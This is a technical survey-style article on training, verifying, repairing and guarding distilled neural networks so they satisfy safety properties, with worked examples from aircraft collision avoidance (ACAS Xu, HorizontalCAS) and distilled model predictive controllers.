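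It makes sense to test the teacher before distilling it. Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend auditing the teacher's errors whenever distillation is used for a safety-relevant purpose, since students readily copy errors.

Where the teacher is wrong, the developer can correct its outputs before the student copies them. Replacing every target above 1 with 1, or with 0.95 to leave a margin, removes the conflict at those inputs. Correcting the outputs is easy for a single limit but harder for a rule about several scores, because the developer has to decide which to change. In 2016, Hu and colleagues published a method that distils logical rules into a network through a teacher. According to Fischer and colleagues, it handles rules about which class is right but not limits on numerical outputs.

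### Letting the teacher label new inputs

Many different outputs can satisfy the rule. A student that outputs 0 throughout the region satisfies "the output is at most 1", but it would be useless as a controller. In ordinary training, a new input has no label, so a developer who samples the region or searches it for violations can apply only the penalty there.

In distillation, the teacher supplies the missing target, so the loss can include M synthetic inputs x′ from the property's region:

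L_total = (1/N) Σ_n ‖s(x_n) − t(x_n)‖² + (μ/M) Σ_m ‖s(x′_m) − t(x′_m)‖² + λ · P

where μ is the weight on the synthetic inputs. The penalty keeps the output within the limit, and the teacher's targets indicate which of the permitted outputs to choose. The weight μ also keeps a small region from getting lost in the average error. The aircraft table suits this approach particularly well, since a developer can look up any situation in it.

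A network teacher is less dependable on synthetic inputs. It may never have trained on anything like them, so its output may be arbitrary or break the rule. More varied inputs also make the teacher harder to match, as Stanton and colleagues showed experimentally.

Agreement with the teacher can also be a rule. Ślusarz and colleagues define the loss so that it can take several networks as arguments, and they give a student and its teacher as an example. A developer could then penalise the student on any input where its output differs from the teacher's by more than a chosen amount. DL2's query language can be used to search for similar disagreements. One of its sample queries searches for an image that one network classifies as an 8 and another as a 9. Images on which the student and teacher disagree show where the student needs more training.

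### What tests of property-driven training found

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues trained a small image network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it against a rule that no output should change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. After ordinary training, the network classified 99.3% of test images correctly. It followed the rule in 85.6% of tests with random changes, but in only 0.5% of tests where a gradient search chose the changes. Training with a DL2 penalty for breaking the rule raised the gradient-search result to 92.4% and lowered accuracy to 97.0%. A penalty based on a fuzzy logic did about as well on the rule, but lowered accuracy to 86.3%.

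Their other case is closer to the aircraft problem. A network with six inputs steers a gliding drone along a straight path by moving the drone's centre of mass, so the network's output is a position between 0.181 and 0.193. The researchers trained one network without a penalty and others with a DL2 penalty for one rule at a time. The table gives the pass rates without and with the penalty, and the root-mean-square error as a share of the output range.

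| Rule | Random tests passed | Searched tests passed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: pitch down | 97% → 100% | 34% → 98% | 3% → 6% |
| Near the path at a suitable angle: moderate output | 23% → 100% | 0% → 95% | 3% → 9% |
| Just above the path, fast and pitching down: pitch up | 0% → 100% | 0% → 95% | 3% → 10% |
| Near the path: output changes only slowly | 58% → 100% | 0% → 72% | 3% → 15% |

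Every penalised network passed all the tests on random inputs, but none passed all the tests on inputs found by search. The error at least roughly doubled each time. For the third rule, the original network had a small error but failed every test, so the targets in the data may conflict with the rule, as a teacher's outputs would if the teacher broke it. All the pass rates are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the researchers tested only 64 inputs per rule. They trained the networks on target values from a dataset, with no distillation loss, and did not run a verifier on them afterward. They say that loss-based methods offer almost no formal guarantees.

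In their 2026 tests, Flinkow and colleagues trained small classifiers with several logics, using five random seeds for each, and attacked every network with a gradient search. They then gave a random subset of the test images to the verifier Marabou, which had 30 seconds to decide whether the rule held everywhere in a small box around each image. The last column below shows the remaining share, for which Marabou found a counterexample.

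| Rule and logic | Accuracy | Passed search | Proved | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, right score above a threshold: DL2 | 97.6% | 100% | 24.2% | 29.2% | 46.6% |
| The same: QLL | 97.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Digits, right class scores highest: Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| The same: DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| The same: QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% |
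| Clothes never confused with shoes: DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| The same: QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% |

In the first row, the search found no violation around any test image, but the verifier found one for nearly half of the images it checked. With Gödel's logic, the search passed 94.7% of images and the verifier refuted almost all of them. Flinkow and colleagues attribute part of the gap to vanishing gradients, because once a network satisfies a DL2 or fuzzy rule at an input, the penalty is flat and the search can't find a nearby violation. Their search has this problem because it maximises the rule's own penalty, whereas Fischer and colleagues' version is protected because it minimises the penalty for the opposite rule. The poor results may therefore be due to the search as much as to DL2's formulas. Results on the threshold rule support this explanation.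 That rule contains no "and" or "or", so the logics differ on it only in whether they cut the penalty off at zero, and STL, an older signed logic, did exactly as well on it as QLL.

QLL had the highest proved rate, or tied for it, under every rule, but its results varied widely. Its 46.0% for digits has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five seeds. The paper gives 97.4% for the clothing rule in its introduction but 87.2% in its results table. On a fourth task, where a network reads the visible faces of a die and must never report two opposite faces, even QLL reached only 14.7%. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative and prove no bound connecting a low loss to a satisfied rule.

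These networks also trained on labels, so the results don't show how a property term would interact with a teacher's soft targets. In *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, Kheterpal and Jeannin proposed to test the combination by compressing the aircraft table again with an "unsafety penalty" in the loss. The penalty would measure the distance between the regions where the student gives each advisory and regions already verified as safe. They planned to vary its weight, run an interval analysis inside the loss, and compare the final loss and the number of proved rules with those of an unconstrained student. The paper describes work in progress and contains no results. They consider the penalty the simplest and most naive of their proposals. They also planned to return to the last safe weights whenever training ended in a violation, and to adjust the final layer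 directly until the outputs were safe.

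## What can guarantee the property when a penalty cannot?

A student trained with a penalty can still break the rule, and a verifier may find the violation. The developer can then retrain the student on the violation, change its weights directly, or leave it unchanged and intercept its unacceptable outputs at run time.

### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

In a counterexample loop, the developer trains the student and runs a verifier on it. If the verifier finds inputs that break the rule, the developer adds them to the training data with corrected outputs and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that the student follows the rule. Computer scientists first used this procedure, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to write programs automatically. *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) adapted it to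 ReLU networks.

They correct each output by the smallest amount that satisfies the rule. If the student outputs y₁ to y_m at the counterexample, a solver looks for changes s₁ to s_m that

minimise s₁² + … + s_m², so that (y₁ + s₁, …, y_m + s_m) satisfies the rule

Their worked example is the network

N(x) = 2 − r(2x + 8) + 5 · r(−3x − 7)

where r is the ReLU function. The rule is that N(x) must not exceed 0 for any x ≤ 0. The verifier returns x = −3, where the output is 10. The smallest correction is −10, so the pair (−3, 0) joins the training data. This pair covers only one input, while the network breaks the rule at every x below about −2.41. The corrected output also lies exactly on the limit, with no margin. To speed up training, the researchers add randomly altered copies of each corrected pair and keep those that obey the rule.

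Zavatteri and colleagues have no teacher, so they choose labels close to the network's own wrong output. In distillation, the teacher can supply the label instead.

The researchers tested the loop on a household robot. Its network has 28 inputs that describe a room and eight outputs that rate how appropriate various chores are, and its training data are 11,050 scenes with average human ratings. The first rule is that mopping must be the least appropriate chore whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. About 2% of the scenes have a child that close, and the ratings break the rule in three-quarters of them, so the network had to learn a rule that most of these ratings contradict. The second rule, which compares two scenes, is that mopping close to a person must never score higher than mopping close to an animal.

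Each round used up to 50 counterexamples and restarted training from random weights. All 30 runs, covering two rules, five network layouts and three learning rates, ended with a proof. The first rule took 16 to 65 rounds and 14 minutes to two and a half hours. The second took 2 to 136 rounds and up to 14 hours. The test loss barely changed for the first rule, but for the second it rose from 0.06 to 0.161 in the worst case.

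The small losses for the first rule may be misleading. Twelve of its fifteen networks ended with a loss of 0.066 or 0.067, whatever their layout. Networks that ignored their inputs and always gave roughly the average ratings would produce this pattern, and they would satisfy the second rule automatically. Zavatteri and colleagues don't report whether their networks did this.

### The loop applied to collision avoidance

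In *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis supervised by Zavatteri and Bresolin, Muraro (2025) applied the loop to aircraft collision avoidance. The teacher is the table of HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. The speeds of both aircraft are fixed, and each of the 40 students takes three inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading.

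Muraro first distilled the table for 1,000 passes through the data, using an asymmetric loss. Each round of the loop then added ten training points per counterexample, continued training from the existing weights for one pass and reran the verifier Marabou. A round took a few seconds. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Rule | Networks retrained | Average rounds | Accuracy lost |
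|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 39 of 40 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 0 of 40 | – | – |
| Intruder far away on the left: clear of conflict | 14 of 40 | 3.3 | 1.03 |
| Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 8 of 8 | 44.4 | 2.02 |
| Intruder far away in front: clear of conflict | 40 of 40 | 6.7 | 1.18 |
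| Intruder near, from the right: strong left | 5 of 40 | 13.0 | 0.43 |
| Intruder far away on the right: clear of conflict | 15 of 40 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak left: strong right | 8 of 8 | 45.1 | 1.31 |
| The six rules that apply to all networks, together | 40 of 40 | 13.9 | 1.29 |

The averages cover the retrained networks, except in the first row, where they cover all 40. Every network was eventually proved to follow its rule or rules. Most lost little accuracy, but one fell by 9.1 points, to about 84.6%. The two rules that took more than 40 rounds are the ones Muraro describes as deviating slightly from the training data. For these rules, training on the original data keeps moving the network back towards the forbidden advisory. Proving six rules together took only slightly more rounds than proving the first alone, because each round corrects violations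 of all six before retraining.

However, the proofs may cover the wrong region. As printed in the thesis, all but one of the rules apply to headings from 3.141592 radians to 0.005 or 0.01 radians above that. The network's inputs stop at 180 degrees (3.141593 radians), so unless a minus sign is missing, almost all of each of those regions lies just beyond the headings the system uses.

### Why the loop may never end

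A rule covers infinitely many inputs, but each round of retraining corrects only a few of them. The network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that fixes one counterexample can create another elsewhere. Training may also fail to fit the corrected points. Kheterpal and Jeannin point out that retraining doesn't guarantee that the old counterexamples are gone or that no new ones have appeared.

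Zavatteri and colleagues accept that the loop could run forever even when a suitable function exists. They argue that it ends with high probability, because a large enough ReLU network can satisfy any achievable rule of this kind and learning theory puts a finite limit on the samples needed. This argument is not a proof, because the developer fixes the network's size beforehand and it may be too small. Learning theory also guarantees only a low probability of error under some distribution of inputs, whereas a verifier rejects a network for a single violation anywhere. Muraro cites a 2023 paper by Boetius, Leue and Sutter that gives some sufficient conditions for the loop to end.

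If two rules cover the same inputs but have opposite requirements, no network can satisfy both. Muraro avoids this by considering only rules whose input regions don't overlap.

### Changing the weights directly

Provable repair replaces retraining with a solver that searches for a weight change guaranteed to remove the given violations. Kheterpal and Jeannin note that this problem is NP-complete in the worst case but becomes a linear program if only the last layer may change. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, which the repair does not change, so each requirement at a given input is a linear inequality in the new weights.

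The earlier example shows how this works. Write the network as

N(x) = b + a₁ · r(2x + 8) + a₂ · r(−3x − 7)

with b = 2, a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 5. At x = −3 both ReLUs output 2, so N(−3) = b + 2a₁ + 2a₂, which must fall from 10 to 0. The smallest total change to the weights is 5. Lowering a₂ from 5 to 0 achieves this, and so does lowering a₁ from −1 to −6.

At x = 0, where the network already obeyed the rule, the first repair leaves the output at −6 and the second changes it to −46. Minimising only the change in weights does not favour the first repair. A developer repairing a student should therefore also limit how much its outputs change on ordinary inputs, for instance by requiring them to stay close to the teacher's.

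Neither repair makes the rule hold everywhere. After the first, the output is still positive for every x below −3. To guarantee the rule across a region, the solver needs requirements that cover every input in it. Between −4 and 0, this network's output consists of two straight pieces that meet at x = −7/3, so imposing the rule at −4, −7/3 and 0 is enough. Lowering a₂ from 5 to −0.4 then satisfies the rule on the whole interval and leaves all outputs above x = −7/3 unchanged. A larger network with several inputs can have a huge number of linear pieces, so the same approach quickly requires a lot of computation.

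The tools PRDNN (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) and APRNN (Tao et al., 2023) automate provable repair, and APRNN preserves the network's architecture. According to Kheterpal and Jeannin, researchers have used these tools to repair counterexamples in some ACAS Xu networks, but the tools can handle only a limited number of input dimensions.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that, for each input in need of repair, bounds the values in the last hidden layer over all inputs that count as similar. A solver then looks for the smallest last-layer change that works for every value within those bounds. The guarantee therefore covers all the similar inputs, but if the bounds are too wide, the solver may change the weights more than necessary or find no solution.

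Repair over a region is harder in theory than verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines the task as changing at most k weights so that the rule holds for every input in the region. The limit keeps the repair small so that the rest of the safety case still holds. One bad input is enough to show that a network breaks the rule, but repairing the network means finding new weights that work for every input in the region. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP, and the paper conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

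In practice, repair tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. Rounding can undo a repair that barely meets the rule, so the developer should verify the network again after rounding.

### Keeping part of the table

A run-time guard does not change the student's weights. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a design for ACAS Xu. The system takes its advice from the networks wherever the developers have shown them to be acceptable, and from stored pieces of the original table, called a safety net, everywhere else.

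The researchers divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box, they compare the advisories that the network can give anywhere inside it with the ones that the table gives there. The network passes if

advisories(network, box) ⊆ advisories(table, box)

If all the corners of a box have the same advisory, the network must give that advisory throughout the box. If they differ, the network may give any of them, because the border between the advisories must pass through the box. DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation program, checks the easy boxes, and slower exact solvers check the others. Any box where the network fails the check goes into the safety net with its table entries. In flight, a check module looks up the current box and calls either the network or the safety net.

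Damour and colleagues tried this with τ at zero and the two speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second, which leaves 304,000 boxes. The exact solvers needed 48 to 63 hours for each network design. The full input space has about 37 billion boxes, 120,000 times as many. The researchers justified fixing the speeds by arguing that slower aircraft mostly receive similar advice. But many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so other speeds need their own check.

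In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the two best designs had 122 MB and 218 MB of networks, with safety nets of only 162 kB and 39 kB. The networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Even with the safety nets included, both designs were far smaller than the 4 GB needed for the tables. The networks are still surprisingly large, since Julian and colleagues' 45 networks need less than 3 MB in total. Boniol and colleagues report quite different figures, with 0.5 MB of networks for each table but at least 65 MB once the safety net is included.

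Christensen and colleagues built their own safety nets for HorizontalCAS and for VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They ran the networks on every grid point of the tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. At run time, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory. It therefore always gives the table's advisory for that grid point, but this may differ from the advice of the original design, which interpolates between grid points. The box method of Damour and colleagues avoids this rounding.

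This method can make even a very inaccurate network exact, but it then needs a larger safety net. The table compares the sizes of the two systems, and its last row gives the memory needed to store the advisories as a plain list, with one byte per grid point and no network.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
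| Networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

So far, the experiment by Christensen and colleagues is stronger evidence for the guarantee than for the compression. They report a size reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, but they compare against the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, a much larger system. Their networks learn only which advisory is best, not the scores, and for that purpose the plain list is smaller than either hybrid. They estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB.

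Boniol and colleagues made exact decision diagrams that take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each 944 MB table and don't need a safety net. The diagrams ran faster on average than the networks on every processor tested. They can't handle encounters with several intruders, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder and the diagrams store no scores.

A system that always agrees with the table can still break a safety property. Boniol and colleagues used their diagrams to check the original tables against the properties of Katz and colleagues and found several violations. For example, when the previous advisory was a right turn, the tables do not always give a strong right turn for a nearby intruder approaching from the left. A safety net would reproduce this violation, but it would correct the networks' violation of property 8, because the table satisfies that property.

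### Checking each plan before following it

A model predictive controller has no table to fall back on. At every time step, it optimises a plan for the next several steps and carries out only the first. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, distil such a controller into a network that outputs the whole plan, so that a guard can check the plan before the system acts on it:

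1. The network proposes a plan for the next N steps.
2. The guard simulates the plan with the system's equations of motion. It rejects the plan if any state or control input exceeds its limits, or if the plan doesn't end in a terminal set, a group of states in which a simple backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. If the plan passes, the guard compares its cost with that of a stored fallback plan and chooses the cheaper one. If it fails, the guard chooses the fallback.
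4. The system carries out the first step of the chosen plan. The remaining steps, followed by one step from the backup controller, become the next fallback.

The fallback is always safe because the chosen plan has already passed the check. Its remaining steps stay within the limits and lead to the terminal set, and the backup controller's extra step keeps the system there. So if the system starts with a safe plan, it has one at every later step. Hose and colleagues prove that the system never breaks its limits and eventually reaches its target, however badly the network copies its teacher.

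In simulations of a chemical reactor and a quadcopter flying near a wall, 99.9% of the reactor runs and 84.8% of the quadcopter runs were safe when the system always followed the network. With the guard, all runs in both simulations were safe. In one flight, the unguarded quadcopter crashed into the wall after 0.9 seconds, while the guarded one avoided it by using the fallback for three time steps.

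The guard used the fallback 48.8% of the time for the reactor and 8.2% for the quadcopter. In almost all of the reactor cases, the network's plan was safe but did no better than the fallback on the control objective. In 72.5% of the quadcopter cases, the network's plan would have broken a limit. A weaker student would be just as safe, but the system would follow old plans more often.

Adding the check preserves most of the speed gained by distillation. The network and the check together took 0.083 milliseconds for the reactor and 0.211 milliseconds for the quadcopter, about four orders of magnitude less than a full optimisation. The check accounts for most of their combined time.

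This guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are accurate. A gust of wind or an error in the quadcopter's assumed mass could make a checked plan unsafe, and Hose and colleagues leave such mismatches to future work. The guarantee also requires a safe plan for the starting state. In practice, a developer without one can follow the network until it proposes a plan that passes the check, but the guarantee begins only then.

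### Building the rule into the output

One extra layer can guarantee a rule about a single output. If s(x) must not exceed c in a region X, the layer outputs the smaller of s(x) and c whenever x lies in X. If the clear-of-conflict advisory must not be selected in X, the layer can swap its score with the runner-up's whenever it ranks first. The rule then holds for any weights, so no verifier is needed.

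*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) applies a correcting layer to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which broke at least one of their safety rules without it. The layer guaranteed safety for all 45, and the paper reports a mean accuracy of 100%.

Such a layer enforces only the stated rule. If the network wrongly chooses "clear of conflict", the layer swaps in a turn, but the turn may be in the wrong direction. The corrected output can also change abruptly at the edge of the region where the rule applies. Limits on how a system behaves over time are harder to build in. Hose and colleagues note that some methods can do this for linear systems but don't extend to non-linear ones.

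### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | What the developer needs | What remains of the compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample loop | If it ends, the rule holds in the whole region | The rule, and a verifier fast enough to run repeatedly | All of it, usually with some loss of accuracy |
| Provable repair | The rule holds at the repaired inputs or regions | The rule, and the inputs or regions to repair | All of it if the architecture stays the same, but other outputs may change |
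| Safety net | The system's advice agrees with the table's | The complete table during development | Depends on how much of the table it must store |
| Plan check | The system stays within its limits over time | Accurate equations of motion, a safe first plan and a backup controller | Nearly all the memory saving and most of the speed |
| Correcting layer | The rule holds for every output | A rule that the layer can enforce | Nearly all of it |

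Only the plan check directly guarantees closed-loop safety. The others enforce a rule or reproduce the table one output at a time.

Network size also affects the choice. The counterexample loop verifies the whole student in every round, so it is impractical for a network like DAVE-2, which verifiers could not handle even once. Repair over a region has the same problem. A plan check or a correcting layer works on the network's outputs, so it can guard a student of any size, as long as the developer can specify which outputs are acceptable.

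## When does closeness to a safe teacher make the student safe?

A developer can apply a safety proof about the teacher to the student if the student stays close enough to the teacher throughout the region. How close it must stay depends on the rule and on the teacher's margin.

### The margin condition

Many output rules are linear, which means that they limit a weighted sum of the outputs:

c₁·y₁ + … + c_k·y_k ≤ b

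Suppose the teacher meets this rule with a margin of at least m everywhere in the region, so its weighted sum never exceeds b − m. Suppose also that each of the student's outputs stays within ε of the teacher's. At worst, every error pushes the sum upwards, and together the errors add ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The student therefore meets the rule if

ε · (|c₁| + … + |c_k|) ≤ m

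For an upper limit on a single output, the coefficients add up to 1, so ε must not exceed m.

A rule that one score must stay above another has the coefficients 1 and −1. The higher score can fall by ε while the lower one rises by ε, so the student is guaranteed to keep the order if 2ε is less than the teacher's smallest gap between the two scores. In the earlier aircraft example, the table gave 10.0 to a left turn and 9.8 to a right turn. Errors below 0.1 could not have changed which turn scored higher, but the student's errors were 0.15.

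If a rule joins several conditions with "and", the teacher needs enough margin on each of them. If it joins them with "or", the teacher needs enough margin on only one condition at each input, and that condition can differ between inputs. For example, the student never gives "clear of conflict" the worst score if, at every input, the teacher scores at least one turn worse than "clear of conflict" by more than 2ε.

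*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) measures closeness as the largest distance between the two networks' output vectors over an input set. If that distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients replaces the sum of absolute values, so the required margin between two scores is √2·ε instead of 2ε. A proof about the small network also carries over to the large one if it has enough margin. Xiang and Shao use compressed networks to speed up verification of the ACAS Xu networks.

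The condition is useless where the teacher has no margin, as on the border between two advisories.

### From training points to every input

A program can compute ε directly when student and teacher are both networks of moderate size. When the teacher is a model predictive controller, it is usually not a network, so *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) obtains ε from the training data and two Lipschitz constants instead.

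Take any input x in the region and the nearest training input, at a distance of at most δ. Between these two points, the teacher's output changes by at most L_t·δ and the student's by at most L_s·δ, where L_t and L_s are their Lipschitz constants. At the training input, the two outputs differ by at most e, the largest training error. Adding the three parts gives

ε ≤ e + (L_t + L_s) · δ

The training error e is a maximum, so a low average loss is not enough.

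A developer can turn the formula around to find out how densely to sample. If the target for ε is 0.1, the largest training error is 0.02 and both Lipschitz constants are 2, then

δ = (0.1 − 0.02) / (2 + 2) = 0.02

Every input must therefore lie within 0.02 of a training input. If distance means the largest difference in any single input value, each training point covers a cube with sides of 0.04, and 25 points along each axis cover the unit cube. That takes 625 points for two inputs, about 9.8 million for five and about 60 million billion for twelve. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which requires a finer grid because the corners of a cube are farther from its centre than its faces are. A square grid needs 1,296 points for two inputs and about 551 million for five.

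This bound can rule out the spike in the earlier example, where the student has a slope of 600 and the teacher is flat. With 3,000 evenly spaced training points, every input lies within 1/6,000 of a sample. If the student matches the teacher exactly at these points and its slope never exceeds 600, it differs from the teacher by at most 0.1 everywhere, which is the teacher's margin. The developer has to know the limit on the slope, because it can't be determined from the samples alone.

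Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues also calculate how the teacher's action changes with the state at each training point, and train the student to match these slopes as well as the actions. In a simulation of an inverted pendulum, this lowered both the largest training error and the student's Lipschitz constant, and either reduction allows the training points to be spaced further apart.

### Moving the targets away from the limit

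Model predictive controllers often leave no margin for a student's error, because the best action is often the strongest one allowed. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) gives an example with two state variables, position and speed, and an action that must lie between −1 and 1. In 72% of the operating region, the controller chooses exactly −1 or 1. A student whose action there is even slightly too strong breaks the limit.

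Li and You solve this by changing the training targets. They shrink the permitted set of actions by ε on every side and replace any target outside the smaller set with the nearest point inside it. A student whose actions are within ε of the new targets then stays inside the original set. In the example, ε is 0.000891, so a target of 1 becomes 0.999109. The controller stays the same, and the student needs no extra computation at run time.

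They trained a student with only 177 parameters, using a loss that approximates the largest error rather than the average. They then proved, by solving a series of optimisation problems covering the whole operating region, that the student is never more than 0.0000143 from its targets and that its output never exceeds 0.9991 in size. Its total distance from the original controller is at most 0.000905, below the 0.0078 that their stability proof allows. The system therefore settles into a set around its target that covers 1% of the operating region.

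Li and You also prove, before any training, a network size that is guaranteed to suffice. Their formula gives about 990 trillion parameters for this example. The gap between that figure and the student's 177 shows how conservative such worst-case formulas are, and why it is useful to train a small student first and bound its error afterwards. The proof was possible because the controller in this example is piecewise linear, with 115 known pieces. In a second example, with twelve state variables, computing the pieces was impractical, so Li and You could only measure errors at test points.

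That second example shows that the permitted error can vary between states. A controller can tolerate larger errors far from its target than close to it, because far away it only has to steer in roughly the right direction. Li and You therefore rescale the student's inputs and outputs so that it is most accurate near the target. For a very small target set, the rescaled student met its variable error limit at 99.4% of test states, while an ordinary student of the same size met the corresponding constant limit at 0.02%. The proof relies on a smaller set inside the target set, and only the rescaled student brought the system into that smaller set. The rescaled student was less accurate far from the target, where its largest error was 0.18, compared with 0.008 for the ordinary one.

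### Designing the controller for an imperfect copy

Shrinking the set of actions protects limits on the action, but limits on the state, such as a maximum temperature, are harder to protect because small errors in the actions can add up over time. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the student's error as a disturbance and design the teacher to withstand it.

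Suppose that an action is wrong by at most ε, and that L_u limits how strongly the next state responds to the action. The error then shifts the next state by at most L_u·ε. Other disturbances, such as noise, add up to w. In every later step, the existing deviation can grow by a factor of L_x, which limits how strongly the next state responds to the current one. After n steps, the real state can differ from the planned one by at most

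r_n = (1 + L_x + … + L_x^(n−1)) · (L_u·ε + w)

The teacher keeps its planned state at least r_n inside the true limits at step n. Its plan must also end in a terminal set where a simple controller can take over, with enough room to absorb the error. Under these conditions, the teacher can always find a valid plan at the next step, even after the worst permitted error. The guarantee covers any student that stays within ε of the teacher, so the student needs no fallback at run time.

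The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable training error e and a larger total error ε.
2. Design the teacher to tolerate ε.
3. Set limits on the Lipschitz constants of the teacher and the student.
4. Estimate the set of states from which the teacher can keep the system safe.
5. Calculate the distance δ, cover that set with training points so that no state is farther than δ from one of them, and run the teacher at each point.
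6. Train the student, then check its largest training error and its Lipschitz constant. If either is too high, train again.

Alsmeier and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. Every half minute, the controller sets the concentration of one feed ingredient to between 1.00 and 1.50. They chose ε = 0.05, a tenth of that range, and e = 0.01. With constants of 3.1531 for the teacher and 3.5 for the student, δ was 0.0060, and covering the set took 6,417,883 training points. The student has three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

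The student's largest training error was 0.0014. Putting this value into the formula gives a bound of about 0.041 on the error at any state, which is within the permitted 0.05. In tests from 100 new starting states, each run for 160 steps, the student broke no limits, and its largest error was 0.00086, almost fifty times smaller than the bound. Nearly all of the bound therefore allows for what the two controllers could do between training points, rather than for errors seen in the tests. The student was also about 35 times faster than the teacher, averaging 0.59 milliseconds per decision compared with 20.73.

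### Which of these numbers are proved?

The bound is only as reliable as its constants. In the reactor experiment, the researchers established some of them for certain and estimated others.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training error | 0.0014 | Measured at every training point |
| Student's Lipschitz constant | At most 3.5 | Proved from the weights |
| Teacher's Lipschitz constant | 3.1531 | Estimated from slopes at 10,000 states |
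| Reactor's response to its state (L_x) | 1.11 | Numerical estimate |
| Reactor's response to the action (L_u) | 0.05 | Numerical estimate |
| Set of states the teacher can keep safe | 31% of the grid points | Estimated on a grid of 194,481 states |

The student's constant is certain because the product of its layers' limits is an upper bound for the whole network. After each training step, the program calculates this product and, if the product exceeds 3.5, shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor.

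The estimate of the teacher's constant is the weakest part of the bound, because the researchers measured slopes at 10,000 states and could have missed a steep stretch between them, just as random tests can miss a spike. With the training error and spacing they achieved, the bound stays below 0.05 as long as the true constant is no more than about 4.59, which is 45% above the estimate. For linear systems, researchers can calculate the constant exactly, as Li and You did.

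Some teachers have no overall Lipschitz constant because their action jumps. A controller steering around an obstacle, for instance, may switch abruptly from passing on the left to passing on the right. The 2025 theorem excludes such teachers. The 2026 paper allows jumps but requires each state to have a nearby training point in the same smooth region, on the same side of any jump. The paper acknowledges that dense coverage alone does not ensure this, since a smooth region can have any shape. A region narrower than the spacing between training points might contain none of them, and the student would then have no information about the teacher's behavior there.

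The proof also assumes that the system never lands exactly on a border between regions. To justify this, Alsmeier and colleagues add small random disturbances with a continuous distribution, so that landing on a border has probability zero. They therefore conclude that the system stays safe "almost surely".

### The price of the margin

A margin for the student's error leaves the teacher less room to act. In the reactor, r_n grows from 0.0035 after one step to about 0.05 after nine, so late in each plan the teacher can use only three-quarters of the permitted range. In a more severe example from the supplement to the 2026 paper, a drone that moves up and down plans 30 steps ahead, and by the last step the margins take up almost a third of its altitude range and more than a third of its speed range. Planning further ahead would tighten the limits further, until no plan could satisfy them.

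Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, avoid most of this growth. They assume that some simple feedback law can pull neighbouring trajectories together, so the effect of an early error fades. Their controller for another chemical reactor plans 180 steps ahead and still tolerates an error of 0.0051 in the action. They calculated that an older method, which also used Lipschitz constants to set the margins, would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹. No training procedure could come close to that, so the way a developer calculates the margin can determine whether a proof is possible in practice.

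### Testing the error instead of bounding it

Hertneck and colleagues did not bound their student's error at every state. They started simulations from random states and compared student and teacher at every step. A run counted as a success if the error stayed within 0.0051 until the system reached the terminal set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives a lower limit on the true success rate. With confidence 1 − α after p independent runs,

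true rate ≥ observed rate − √(ln(2/α) / (2p))

They ran 34,980 simulations, and 99.87% succeeded. Subtracting the formula's margin of 0.87 percentage points gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of random starting states lead to a safe run. The whole procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on a desktop computer.

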